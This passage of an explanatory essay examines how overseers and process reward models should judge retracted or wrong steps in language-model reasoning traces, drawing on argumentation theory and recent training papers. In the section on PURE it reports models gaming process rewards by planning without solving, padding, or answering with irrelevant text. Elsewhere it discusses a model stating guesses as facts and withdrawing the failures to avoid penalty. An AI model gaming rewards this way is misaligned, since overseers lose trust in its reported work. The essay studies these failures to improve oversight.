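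The last remark in a trace doesn't always settle the matter, although Dung offers the theory as an account of the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025), in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, built puzzles in which witnesses accuse one another of lying. If each witness after the first accuses only the one before, the first is believable exactly when the number of witnesses is odd. In another puzzle, Bob and Charlie both say that Alice is lying, and Dan says that Charlie is lying. Dan speaks last, but he answers only Charlie, so Bob's accusation still stands and nobody should believe Alice. In the same way, a model that raises two objections to a step and answers only one has not restored the step.

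Defeat also spreads to dependent steps. *Supplement to Defeasible Reasoning* (Koons, 2021) states Pollock's rule that a conclusion is undefeated if and only if its immediate ancestors are undefeated and all its defeaters are defeated. The 84 at s3 is therefore defeated along with the 34, as it is in a truth maintenance system.

### Provisional and final conclusions

In an ordinary proof, a derived line stays derived. The logician Diderik Batens developed adaptive logics, in which a derived line can be withdrawn and later reinstated even though the premises stay the same. *On a Partial Decision Method for Dynamic Proofs* (Batens 2002) describes one such logic for reasoning from premises that turn out to be inconsistent.

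Each line of a dynamic proof lists its claim, the lines it comes from, the rule used, and a condition. The condition lists contradictions that are assumed to be false. If later lines cast doubt on a condition, every line that relies on it is marked and counts as not derived. The marks are recalculated at each stage, so a line can also lose its mark.

Batens gives a nine-line example. Its first five lines are premises:

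1. p and q and t
2. not-p or r
3. not-q or s
4. not-p or not-q
5. If t, then not-p

In classical logic, r follows from p and "not-p or r" because p rules out not-p. If p and not-p are both true, r no longer follows, since not-p alone makes "not-p or r" true. So line 6 derives r only on the condition that p and not-p are not both true, and line 7 derives s on the same condition for q.

| Line | Claim | From | Condition | After line 7 | After line 8 | After line 9 |
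|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | r | 1, 2 | p is not contradictory | stands | marked | marked |
| 7 | s | 1, 3 | q is not contradictory | stands | marked | stands |
| 8 | p or q is contradictory | 1, 4 | none | | stands | stands |
| 9 | p is contradictory | 1, 5 | none | | | stands |

Line 8 shows that at least one of p and q is contradictory but not which one, so both are suspect and lines 6 and 7 get marks. Line 9 then shows that p is contradictory. That is enough to explain line 8, so q is no longer suspect and line 7 loses its mark. Nothing that follows from these premises can change the marks again.

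After line 7, both r and s were provisionally derivable, which Batens calls "derivable at a stage", but only s is finally derivable. A claim is finally derived when its line is unmarked and any extension of the proof that marks the line can be extended further to remove the mark.

Batens calls a provisional verdict a fallible but sensible estimate of the final one, and says it may improve as the proof goes on but never gets worse. This can only be true of the overall insight into the premises, because the verdict on s was right after line 7 and wrong after line 8. Horsten and Welch (2007) doubt even the broader claim. They show that the set of final consequences can be so complex that it is questionable whether finite proofs approximate it ever more closely. Their results allow for infinitely many premises, but for finitely many premises in the propositional part of this logic, Batens has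 a procedure that always stops with the right verdict.

Pollock similarly distinguishes justified conclusions from warranted ones. A conclusion is justified if it is undefeated by the reasoning done so far, and warranted if it would be undefeated by all the reasoning that could be done from the same information. A sophisticated reasoner can't wait until a claim is warranted before accepting it, because it would first have to establish that the claim's negation is not a theorem of logic, and no mechanical procedure can do this in every case where it is true. Pollock concludes that people and machines have to accept claims based on the reasoning they have done so far and retract some of them later.

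The end of a trace is just another stage. The verdicts stop changing there because the model stops writing, which doesn't make them final in Batens's sense. In trace C, for example, the wrong 17 still stands at the end.

### Suppositions and their discharge

Some false lines need no defeater, because the model never asserted them. Here is a short proof by contradiction about the number that caused the trouble at s2:

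1. Suppose there are 34 multiples of 3 from 1 to 100.
2. The 34th positive multiple of 3 is 3 × 34 = 102.
3. So 102 is no greater than 100.
4. But 102 is greater than 100.
5. So there are not 34 multiples of 3 from 1 to 100.

The proof contains no error, even though line 1 makes the same false claim as s2 and line 3 is absurd. Line 3 depends on the supposition, so it commits the model only to a true conditional: if there were 34 multiples of 3 in the range, 102 would be no greater than 100. At line 5 the model discharges the supposition, which means it draws a conclusion that no longer depends on the supposition. In this kind of proof, the conclusion is that the supposition is false.

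After the discharge, the model may no longer use lines 1 and 3. If it then wrote "Adding the 34 to the 50 gives 84", it would be treating a supposition as a fact, and the 34 would become an actual error. The same would happen if it never discharged the supposition and gave an answer that relied on it. An overseer therefore has to check where a supposition ends as well as where it begins.

Suppositions are common in real traces. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used language models to label the steps of 1,260 traces on mathematics, science and debating questions. They found 161 patterns of proof by contradiction and 2,514 in which the model assumed one alternative after another. They argue that deliberate errors that follow from a false assumption should be treated differently from ordinary errors, and suggest judging such reasoning by whether the assumption was plausible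 or the search covered every case.

A supposition is harder to recognise when the wording is loose. "Say there are 34" could open a proof by contradiction or introduce a rough guess for use in later steps. The next few lines usually show which it is.

### When an overseer can judge a step

These theories suggest that a step's status depends on the whole trace, since later steps can defeat or reinstate it, and that overseers therefore can't make a final judgment about a step when the model writes it. Both of the argument's premises need qualifying.

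The premise that a step's status can always change holds for whether the step has undefeated support and whether the answer ends up relying on it, but not for whether the step is true. There are 33 multiples of 3 from 1 to 100, so an overseer with a calculator can tell at s2 that the 34 is wrong, and nothing the model writes afterwards will make it right. The overseer can't yet tell whether the mistake will affect the answer, because traces A and B diverge only after s4.

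Correctly judging whether a supposition is true tells an overseer little, because the model may be about to refute it. In the coding agent's case, the overseer may also be unable to tell whether the list is sorted until someone runs the function.

The other premise is that the overseer has to judge before the later steps exist. This is usually false in training, where the trace is complete before anyone rewards it, so an overseer who scores each step using only the text before it ignores available information. The premise is often true in live monitoring, because a monitor that waits for the end of the trace may be too late to stop anything. A live monitor therefore has to act on provisional verdicts, as Pollock's reasoner does.

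When a step leads to an action, the step's status when the agent acts is what counts, because retracting the step later does not undo the action. Suppose an agent concludes that a folder holds only temporary files, deletes it, and then finds that it held the user's photographs. Saying "I was wrong about that folder" withdraws the conclusion but does not restore the photographs.

An overseer can often judge whether a step is true as soon as it appears, but has to wait for the complete trace to judge whether the final answer relies on it. When a step leads to an action, the overseer needs to judge the step before the action happens.

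### A fault when written, and status at the end

An obvious objection to judging steps by how they turn out is that a claim can be unjustified when the model makes it, and withdrawing it later doesn't change that. A bookkeeper who enters invented figures and corrects them before the audit has still been careless.

The objection is sound, but it concerns a different question. Status at the end bears on whether to trust the answer. A fault when written bears on how well the model reasons. The two can come apart in either direction:

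| When written | At the end | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Justified | Stands | The model works out that there are 33 multiples of 3, and no later step counts against it. |
| Justified | Defeated | The agent trusts the documentation about the sorted list, then sees the output. |
| Unjustified | Stands | The model guesses 33, states it as a fact, and later confirms it by calculation. |
| Unjustified | Defeated | The model guesses 34, states it as a fact, and later refutes it by calculation. |

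Pollock argues that having to withdraw a belief after acting on it doesn't show that a reasoner is irrational. The reasoner may have lacked information or the time to reason further. This argument excuses the coding agent but not the guesses, and it doesn't imply that every withdrawn step is blameless.

An overseer looking for faults of this kind should consider only what information the model had at the time and how confidently it stated the claim. A later retraction is not evidence for or against such a fault.

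In practice this standard is hard to apply. The model gives no working for the 50 at s1 or the 34 at s2, so the two claims have the same written support. If only s2 looks careless, that is because the reader knows it is wrong. An overseer could treat both claims as unsupported, but this would penalise many correct steps. It could instead mark s2 down for being false, but that is different from being unjustified. A model may also have good grounds for a number without writing them down. The distinction is clearest where the trace gives reasons, or where the model asserts something it could not have known, such as the result of a test it has not run.

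### From loose prose to a graph

All these methods take the structure of the argument as given. Dung treats an argument as an abstract entity and pays no special attention to its internal structure. In Batens's proofs, each line comes with its sources and its condition. But a reasoning trace is prose, so someone has to decide which sentences are arguments and which arguments attack others.

How an overseer records a remark like "Wait, is that right?" can determine whether the previous step counts as defeated. If the overseer enters it in the graph as an argument against that step, and the model moves on without answering it, the step is defeated, even if the step was a calculation and the remark only a passing doubt. Lee and colleagues avoid this by giving remarks that express doubt about a step a "negative" or "uncertain" link, and using "attack" links only for steps that contradict or explicitly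 correct an earlier one.

People can apply such a scheme consistently. Lee and colleagues had pairs of annotators independently label 31 traces, choosing from 8 types of step and 14 types of link. Agreement was 0.89 for steps and 0.92 for links, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. One of the researchers had divided the traces into steps for all the annotators beforehand, so the figures don't measure disagreement about where a step begins and ends.

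Automatic labelling was less reliable. The best models had F1 scores of 0.865 for types of step but only 0.646 for links. F1 penalises both missed and spurious labels and has a maximum of 1. The links matter most for defeat. If a program missed the single arrow from Reply to Objection, it would accept the objection and reject the correct count of 33.

Another option is to record the structure as the reasoning happens. *TRACE* (2026) argues that language models have no built-in machinery for defeaters or attack graphs, and proposes a format with a separate, testable field for objections and how they were resolved. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) applies Dung's framework to conversations with language models. Its verifier records dependencies and attacks, and updates the standing of each argument as the conversation proceeds, without recomputing a whole extension each time. These updates take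 little computation once the records exist, but the verifier, like a truth maintenance system, can follow only recorded links.

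## The view that every wrong step counts

On the strictest view, a wrong step counts against a trace even if the model later withdraws it. One argument is that the 34 at s2 stays wrong whatever the model writes later. An overseer who judges only whether each step is true never has to revise a correct verdict or work out which steps depend on which.

Judging every step strictly also catches answers that are right by luck. *Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from a small model that had to count the three-digit numbers with an odd number of even digits. The model counted five choices for an even first digit, when there are four (2, 4, 6 and 8), and four choices for an odd first digit, when there are five. Two of its subtotals were 25 too high and two were 25 too low, so the errors cancelled and it reached the right answer, 450. A program that compared final answers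 accepted the solution, but a stronger model that read the steps rejected it. Trace C has the same kind of fault.

The third argument concerns incentives. A model can take back a claim just by writing "wait". If an overseer excused every retracted claim, the model could state guesses as facts and withdraw the ones that failed. It would gain nothing by doing this under a rule that counted every wrong step.

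### How process reward models learn

Most work that applies a strict standard does so through process reward models, which score the separate steps of a trace. The standard recipe comes from Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*:

1. A language model writes solutions to mathematics problems, with one step per line.
2. People mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, and stop at the first incorrect step.
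3. A second language model learns to predict, at the end of each step, whether the step is correct.
4. To score a whole solution, the researchers multiply these probabilities together, which gives the model's estimate that every step is correct.

Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, or roughly 11 per solution. Their best process reward model picked a correct solution from many candidates for 78.2% of a representative set of test problems. It clearly beat a model trained only on whether final answers were right.

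Lightman and colleagues gave two reasons for stopping at the first incorrect step. The first reason was to make a fair comparison with outcome supervision. Both methods reveal that a wrong solution contains a mistake, and process labels that stop at the first mistake add only its location. The second was to limit the work of labelling, since anyone checking a solution without an answer key already has to look for its first mistake. Neither reason implies that the later steps are wrong.

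Other researchers labelled the later steps as wrong too, a practice known as the first-error rule. *AutoPRM* (2024) uses a definition from earlier work by Uesato and colleagues, in which a step contains a significant error if its reasoning is incorrect or if the solution can no longer succeed "without revising that step". Although this definition allows for revision, every step after the first significant error is labelled incorrect.

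*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) turns the idea into an axiom by assuming that if any step is incorrect, the final answer is wrong. Every step in a solution with a right answer must then be correct. Trace A ends in the right answer, so its claim that there are 34 multiples of 3 would count as correct. The axiom only makes sense for solutions in which the model never repairs a mistake. The paper acknowledges that a later step need not depend on all the earlier ones.

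### The first-error rule in 2026

The rule was designed for short solutions, but it is still used now that solutions are longer. One reason is ProcessBench, a widely used test of process reward models. A model must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none, and its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses this test, and *CausalOPD* (2026) adds supervision on the first wrong step to the training of a smaller model by a larger one.

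Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, define the training objective itself by the position j of the first wrong step:

log p(j) = log P(step j is wrong) + the sum, over every earlier step t, of log P(step t is right)

The formula includes no steps after j. They explain that after the first error, it may become unclear what it means for a step to be correct. That is a reason to leave the later steps unlabelled, as their formula does, but not to label them wrong.

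In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had a language model write proofs in ordinary prose and pair each step with a formal version that the proof checker Lean could test. They label the first step that fails, and every step after it, as incorrect. In one example, step 5 of a six-step proof contains an unjustified claim. Under their reward formula, a verifier that flags step 5 but passes step 6 would earn 0.65 instead of 1.

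With 10,634 proofs and no human labels, this training raised the share of test proofs on which a small verifier labelled every step correctly from 48.2% to 74.7%. The same training on PRM800K reached 60.3%. However, the proof data contain little self-correction. The model wrote each proof in one pass without seeing Lean's output, and the researchers removed incorrect proofs in which the failing step stated its own error.

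*GPRM* (2026) aims to make verdicts more consistent along a trace. Without access to its earlier judgments, a process reward model found the first error but failed to apply that diagnosis to later steps in 45.1% of cases. Giving it those judgments reduced this to 35.5%. That is an improvement if the later steps build on the error, but the verdict should change after a genuine correction.

An overseer can count every wrong step without adopting the first-error rule. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, treats a protocol as correct only if all its steps are, but doesn't automatically treat the steps after an early error as wrong. The strict view requires only that every step be correct.

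### Rewarding the part before the error

Finding the first error is useful in training, because much of a failed trace may be sound. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 wrong solutions and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. On average, this correct part made up 34% of the solution. They then had a model attempt 30 competition problems 32 times each. For eight problems on which every attempt failed, the model found the right answer at least once when it restarted from the correct part of a failed attempt. Their training method therefore rewards the correct part and penalises only what follows.

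Cliff uses a similar split. A teacher model finds the first mistake in each incorrect trace, and the training then assigns credit as follows:

| Part of the trace | Credit |
|---|---|
| All of a correct trace | A₊ − b |
| An incorrect trace, before the first mistake | λA₊ − b |
| An incorrect trace, from the first mistake onwards | A₋ − b |

A₊ and A₋ are the credits that correct and incorrect traces would get under DeepSeek-AI's method, and b is an offset that makes the average credit zero across all tokens, the small units of text a model reads and writes. In the earlier example, where 4 of 16 traces are correct, A₊ is about 1.73 and A₋ about −0.58. If all traces are equally long and each incorrect one makes its first mistake halfway through, b is about 0.22. With λ set to 0, as Han and colleagues recommend, the correct traces get about +1.52, and the incorrect ones get about −0.22 before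 the mistake and −0.79 after it.

With its strongest teacher, Cliff raised one small model's average score on four mathematics tests to 65.7, compared with 61.7 for ordinary outcome rewards. Raising λ to 1 lowered the score to 64.0 and lengthened the average response from 1,506 to 1,959 tokens. Han and colleagues attribute this to an incentive to pad the correct part of a response before attempting anything difficult.

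They justify ignoring what follows the first mistake by analogy with logic, where "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, whether or not B is true. They don't offer this as a proof, and the analogy covers only steps that depend on the mistake. The calculation at s4, that 3 × 34 is 102, does not depend on the claim that there are 34 multiples of 3.

Cliff is less strict than its name suggests, because it instructs the teacher never to flag "a failed attempt corrected later". In trace B, a teacher that accepted the retraction at s4 would excuse the 34 and place the first mistake at s3 or s6. Cliff is therefore evidence that locating the first *uncorrected* error helps training, but it does not support penalising withdrawn steps.

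Its tests also show that judging whether a step is right can be hard, even if the answer doesn't depend on what comes later. On 100 traces, half of them right, three teachers with a correct reference solution judged 91 to 93 traces correctly, but they placed the first mistake an average of 1.2 to 3.8 sentences away from where human experts did. With an incorrect reference solution, the two weaker teachers judged only 60 and 51 traces correctly.

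### Once wrong, always wrong?

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, state the strict view formally. Let y(t) be 1 if the first t steps of a trace contain an error, and 0 if they don't. Then

y(t+1) ≥ y(t)

because adding a step can't remove an error that is already there. This property is called error monotonicity. It follows that a whole trace is correct only if every step is, just as a chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

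As a claim about what a trace contains, the inequality can't fail. Jia and colleagues motivate it, however, by saying that the steps after an error inherit it, which is a claim about what those steps rest on. The table compares the two for the counting problem, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

| Step | Trace contains an error so far (A, B and C) | Step is wrong or rests on an error: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
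| s1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| s6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| s7 (trace A only) | 1 | 0 | | |

The second column never goes back to 0. All the other columns do at s4, because the correction doesn't depend on the 34. The value stays at 0 in trace A but returns to 1 in traces B and C. To judge whether to trust the answer, an overseer needs the value in the last row of each trace, which can't be read from the second column.

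Jia and colleagues limit their main argument to reasoning without self-correction, and concede in an appendix that a trace with a corrected mistake can violate the strict weakest-link principle. They propose drawing the reasoning as a graph of claims and what each one follows from, deleting whatever the model has retracted, and judging only what remains. Deleting claims can make a faulty graph sound, although adding them still can't.

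In trace A, this extension would remove the 34 and the 84 and leave a correct derivation. In trace B, the verdict would depend on how the graph handled the 84, which the model never explicitly retracted but used again at s6. Jia and colleagues present the extension as a concept and report no test of it. Using it would also mean giving up the strict view, since a withdrawn error would no longer count.

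### Scoring a trace by its worst step

If one wrong step is enough to spoil a trace, it makes sense to score the trace by its worst step. Developers often do this when choosing among finished answers. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to training with a method called PURE.

Reinforcement learning usually credits each step with its return, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end:

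G(t) = r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …

Here r(t) is the reward for step t, and γ is a discount of at most 1 on later rewards. PURE replaces the sum with a minimum. If w is the step with the lowest reward and n is the last step, then

G(t) = min(r(t), …, r(n)) if t ≤ w, and G(t) = 0 if t > w

Every step up to and including the worst one receives that step's reward, on the grounds that the earlier steps led to it. Later steps receive no reward.

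Suppose a process reward model gave the steps of trace A the following illustrative rewards, and γ is 1:

| Step | Reward | Return with sums | Return with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1: 50 multiples of 2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | −0.8 |
| s2: 34 multiples of 3 | −0.8 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| s3: total 84 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 0 |
| s4: correction to 33 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| s5: total 83 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| s6: 16 multiples of 6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
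| s7: answer 67 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With sums, the wrong claim at s2 has a positive return because four good steps come later. More good-looking steps would raise that return further, whether or not they helped to solve the problem. With the minimum, extra steps can't raise the score, but neither can the correction at s4. The trace would score −0.8 even if the model had stopped at s3 and answered 84.

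PURE approximates the minimum by giving lower rewards more weight, so in practice s3 would receive a small penalty of its own. The method also subtracts a baseline calculated from other responses to the same question, but this shifts every step in a trace equally, so the correction gets no special credit.

### What PURE achieved, and how models gamed it

Cheng and colleagues trained three models and measured their average scores on five sets of math problems. Training for the combined version used known answers for only a tenth of the problems.

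| Model | Before training | Process rewards only | Final-answer rewards only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Process rewards alone did about as well as final-answer rewards, and needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests. Combining the two did best, although most of the combination's five-point lead over final-answer rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from a single test, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 and final-answer rewards scored 60.0.

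The difference between using the minimum and using the sum was much larger. Training with summed rewards collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average score had fallen to around 30, well below the model's starting score. Training with the minimum stayed stable for over 200 steps.

The researchers saw models game the process rewards in three ways:

- **Thinking without solving.** The process reward model gave higher rewards to steps that planned an approach than to steps that carried it out. With summed rewards, the model learned to keep planning and never solve the problem. Switching to the minimum prevented this.
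- **Putting everything in one step.** One way of calculating the baseline penalised responses with many steps, so the model learned to write a single enormous step. A baseline calculated per token fixed this.
- **Saying nothing relevant.** The model answered with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or an empty response. The process reward model read from left to right and gave these openings high rewards, unaware that no solution would follow.

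The last of these still appeared at about step 270 when training used the minimum with only process rewards. Cheng and colleagues blame the design of the process reward model, but the strict standard itself does little to prevent the problem, since a response that makes no claims contains no wrong ones. Adding final-answer rewards largely solved it. On problems with known answers, these rewards also encourage the model to correct mistakes, because a correction that leads to the right answer earns credit for the whole trace.

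These experiments show that the minimum is a safer basis for training than the sum. They don't show that corrections should earn nothing, because Cheng and colleagues didn't compare PURE with a method that removes withdrawn steps before taking the minimum.

### The verdict on the three traces

The first-error rule gives traces A, B and C the same verdict, marking s1 right and everything from s2 onwards wrong. Scoring by the worst step also gives all three the same result if the 34 is the worst step in each. The strict overseer rightly rejects B and C, but raises a false alarm on A.

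This may do no harm when one of the candidates the overseer is choosing among contains no errors. But if the only candidates are A, B and C, the rule gives the overseer no reason to prefer the one with a sound answer.

Multiplying step scores can even favour the wrong trace. Suppose a process reward model has learned the first-error rule and gives s1 a 0.95 probability of being correct and every later step 0.05. Trace A has six later steps and trace B has five, so A's score is a twentieth of B's. A's extra step is where the model redoes the sum. Real scores would be less uniform, but process reward models do misjudge repaired solutions in tests.

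Multiplication also penalises length. If a model gave each of 400 correct steps a 0.99 probability, the whole trace would score under 0.02.

### Proofs and procedures that should contain no errors

Defenders of strictness can reply that some texts should contain no wrong steps. A proof has no separate final answer to check, as Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues point out, so its correctness depends on whether each step follows from the ones before. A mathematician who found "there are 34 multiples of 3" in a published proof, followed two lines later by "no, 33", would ask the author to rewrite it. Rewriting a short proof takes little work, and later readers then don't have to check whether the correction was carried through everywhere it was needed.

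The case is stronger when people carry out the steps as they read. A technician who follows a laboratory protocol line by line may add the wrong reagent before reaching the line that corrects it. A nurse who reads a dose from the middle of a calculation may give the wrong amount. In both cases the retraction comes too late, as it does for an agent that has already deleted a folder.

This reply justifies a strict standard for a finished proof or procedure, but not for the working that produced it. A model can try a wrong count, discover the mistake and then write out a clean derivation. An overseer who needs an error-free protocol can reject any draft containing a wrong step without penalising the model for its earlier attempts.

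## The view that only the final answer or argument counts

The most lenient view has two versions. In the first, the overseer checks only the final answer, as DeepSeek-AI mostly did when it trained DeepSeek-R1. In the second, the overseer also asks for a written argument, checks it line by line, and ignores the exploration before it. Both versions excuse any mistake that stays in the exploration.

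Checking only the final answer takes little work, because a program can compare it with the right one and nobody has to divide the trace into steps or interpret words like "wait". The model also can't raise its score by writing steps that merely look good. But this method needs an answer key, which a user with a new question doesn't have. A final argument can be checked without a key, as long as some person or system is able to judge it.

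### Exploring without asserting

One argument for leniency is that people answer for what they assert, and exploring an idea is different from asserting it. The philosopher Hamblin (1970), in *Fallacies*, made the idea of answering for a statement precise. Hamblin studied conversations that follow fixed rules, and gave each participant a commitment store, a list of the statements that they currently stand by. Two of the moves matter here:

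- "No commitment S" withdraws the statement S from the speaker's store.
- "Resolve S" challenges someone who is committed to both S and its negation, and they must then withdraw one of the two.

Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, explains that a commitment store is a public profile of a participant, not a state of mind. An overseer can therefore keep a commitment store for a language model without deciding what the model believes. Girle (1997), in *Belief Sets and Commitment Stores*, argues that withdrawing a statement from a store is essentially the same as contraction in the AGM theory.

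In trace A, the 34 enters the store at s2 and leaves it at s4. The model no longer endorses it by the end, so an overseer who judges the final store has no reason to count it.

The argument fits suppositions better than it fits s2, where the model states flatly that there are 34 multiples of 3, then uses that number as a premise at s3. *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (Krabbe, 1999) distinguishes assertions, which speakers must defend if challenged, from mere concessions, which they only allow the other side to use. The premises of a speaker's own argument are assertions in this sense. This counts against the reply, which a defender of leniency could make, that the model addresses only its final answer to the user and so asserts nothing to anyone before that.

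Krabbe also describes what else a speaker gives up when retracting a claim. In one example, Peter argues that the fine skating weather will hold because John says the almanac predicts it. When Olga questions the almanac, Peter drops it and cites weather reports instead. He withdraws his whole first argument, including the premise that John is trustworthy, but he is still committed to his forecast and has to defend it in another way.

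Applied to trace B, this rule removes the argument that derives 84 from 50 and 34 but leaves the model committed to 84. If an opponent challenged that number, the model would have no argument to support it. No one does, so the model uses 84 in its final calculation. A commitment store therefore doesn't protect against live errors unless someone challenges the claims that have lost their support.

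Unlimited retraction is a problem between people too. Krabbe notes that in one of Hamblin's systems, both sides can keep retracting commitments forever. He recommends attaching a small penalty to retraction, for example by having one retraction force others. Walton describes a rule against insincere retractions: if a player says "No commitment A" while still committed to A, A goes on the player's open list of commitments, and the opponent can use it against them. An overseer could likewise hold a model to a number that it retracted but kept using.

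Krabbe's larger proposal, developed with Walton, combines two kinds of dialogue. The main discussion is permissive, so participants can change their minds, but it contains stricter subdialogues in which they argue from clearly stated commitments. This is close to the second version of the lenient view, which allows free exploration first and then requires a final argument that holds up.

### A proof that passed a computer check

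Mathematics has the clearest examples of arguments that an overseer can judge without knowing how they were reached. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a proof by an AI model that the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false. The conjecture is about polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. It held that the number of edges needed to travel between any two corners is at most some fixed polynomial in the number of dimensions and sides. Kalai (2026) recalls in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that Polymath3, a collaborative project Kalai ran in 2010, had tried to settle the same question.

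An OpenAI model's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture passed the proof checker Lean. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, accepts the result because it has a Lean certificate, without having looked at the proof. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing time the work took, what it asked the model to do, or how much its researchers steered the result. This information would help in judging the model's capability, but the proof is valid without it. The model may have tried any number of false lemmas first, but Lean would have rejected a finished proof that relied on one.

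A Lean proof guarantees only the statement that Lean checked. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis says that solving 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper. Both bounds refute the hypothesis, but anyone who wants to use the stronger one has to rely on the written argument.

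Many AI proofs have no Lean version. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists results from the same OpenAI repository and repeats its warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." Someone has to read those proofs line by line, but that reader needs only the finished proof, not the model's earlier attempts.

### Why exploration can be worth rewarding

So far the argument has been that exploration does no harm. *Beyond Markovian*, by Zhang and colleagues, goes further and argues that exploration can be part of the best way to solve a problem. It defines reflective exploration as returning to an earlier state after an exploratory step, in order to act differently there. A sentence such as "Let's reconsider the geometric relationship" counts as a backtracking action, which in effect disregards one or more previous steps.

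The benefit comes from what the policy learns from a failed attempt, as in the example with four equally likely answers, and it grows with the number of possible answers. If the answers are the endpoints of a binary tree with d levels, a policy that can't react to feedback has a 1 ÷ 2^(d−1) chance of success, which is 1 in 1,024 for 11 levels. The adaptive policy still succeeds eventually, although it may visit hundreds of wrong endpoints first. An overseer who penalised each wrong endpoint would penalise the steps that made the search work.

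In a small experiment, a model had to write one of three symbols three times in a row within 29 symbols, the shortest length that can contain every possible triplet. The rewarded symbol was always 0 or 1 during training, and 2 in the test. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write the two triplets that had worked in training, and it did poorly on the test. The researchers' method, BARL, gave credit for trying triplets that the model hadn't yet ruled out, and what the model learned carried over to the new symbol.

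For mathematics problems, BARL collects several candidate answers from the model's own attempts and adds the right one. It then values each step under every candidate, and weights each value by two things:

- how probable the model currently considers that candidate
- how well the candidate has predicted the rewards for earlier steps

On four sets of problems, BARL raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 60.3%, compared with 58.4% for DeepSeek-AI's outcome-reward method. For two larger models, the gains were 1.6 and 0.4 percentage points. BARL also needed up to 50% fewer tokens than the outcome-reward method in tests with the smallest model.

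These results support tolerating wrong attempts, but they don't show that answer-only rewards are enough. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can earn the maximum outcome reward by memorising the training answers, without ever reflecting. They also observed this in practice when a model limited to 32-token responses learned to skip its reasoning and write only the answer. It matched the training accuracy of a model allowed 1,024 tokens, but did poorly on new problems.

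The BARL results also don't support rewarding backtracking for its own sake. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model reflected more often than the BARL version and got fewer answers right. BARL rewards steps for the information they yield, so it has to score steps inside the trace.

### Monte Carlo step labels

Final answers can also provide feedback on separate steps. Monte Carlo estimation, a common way to label training data for process reward models, works like this:

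1. Cut a solution off after the step to be labelled.
2. Have a model write K different continuations from that point.
3. Count how many of them reach the right final answer.
4. Turn the count into a label. The soft label is the share of continuations that succeed. The hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds, and 0 if none do.

The method counts a step as good if right answers tend to follow it, so it judges even the middle of a trace by final answers. Developers can label millions of steps this way because no person has to read them.

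Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, object that a step's label depends on which model writes the continuations, even though the step's correctness does not. So a correct step gets a low label if the model later fails for other reasons, and a wrong step gets a high label if the model later corrects the mistake.

A defender of answer-only judgment could reply that the label only estimates the chance of success from that point, and that a mistake barely lowers this chance if the model nearly always repairs it. This is a good reply if the same model will finish the solution, but not if developers use the labels to teach a process reward model which steps are correct.

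Xie and colleagues report that a process reward model trained on ordinary Monte Carlo labels gave an incorrect step 88.9 out of 100. The task was to add the smallest and largest prime factors of 10,101. The solution correctly reached 3 × 7 × 481 but then treated 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37.

### Discounting the repaired continuations

To correct the labels, Xie and colleagues have a second language model read each successful continuation. A continuation that reached the right answer by explicitly correcting the step no longer counts as evidence for that step. They then calculate the labels as before.

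Suppose we cut the counting trace after the wrong 34 at s2 and sample eight continuations. The numbers here are invented for illustration:

| Continuation | How many | Answer | Success before relabelling | Success after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the 34 and carries the correction through | 3 | 67 | Yes | No |
| Keeps the 34 and wrongly counts 17 multiples of 6 | 1 | 67 | Yes | Yes |
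| Keeps the 34 and makes no other mistake | 4 | 68 | No | No |

The soft label for s2 falls from 4/8 to 1/8, a clear improvement. The hard label stays at 1 because a single lucky continuation is enough to keep it there. Relabelling removes the credit a step gets from repairs, but not the credit it gets from errors that cancel.

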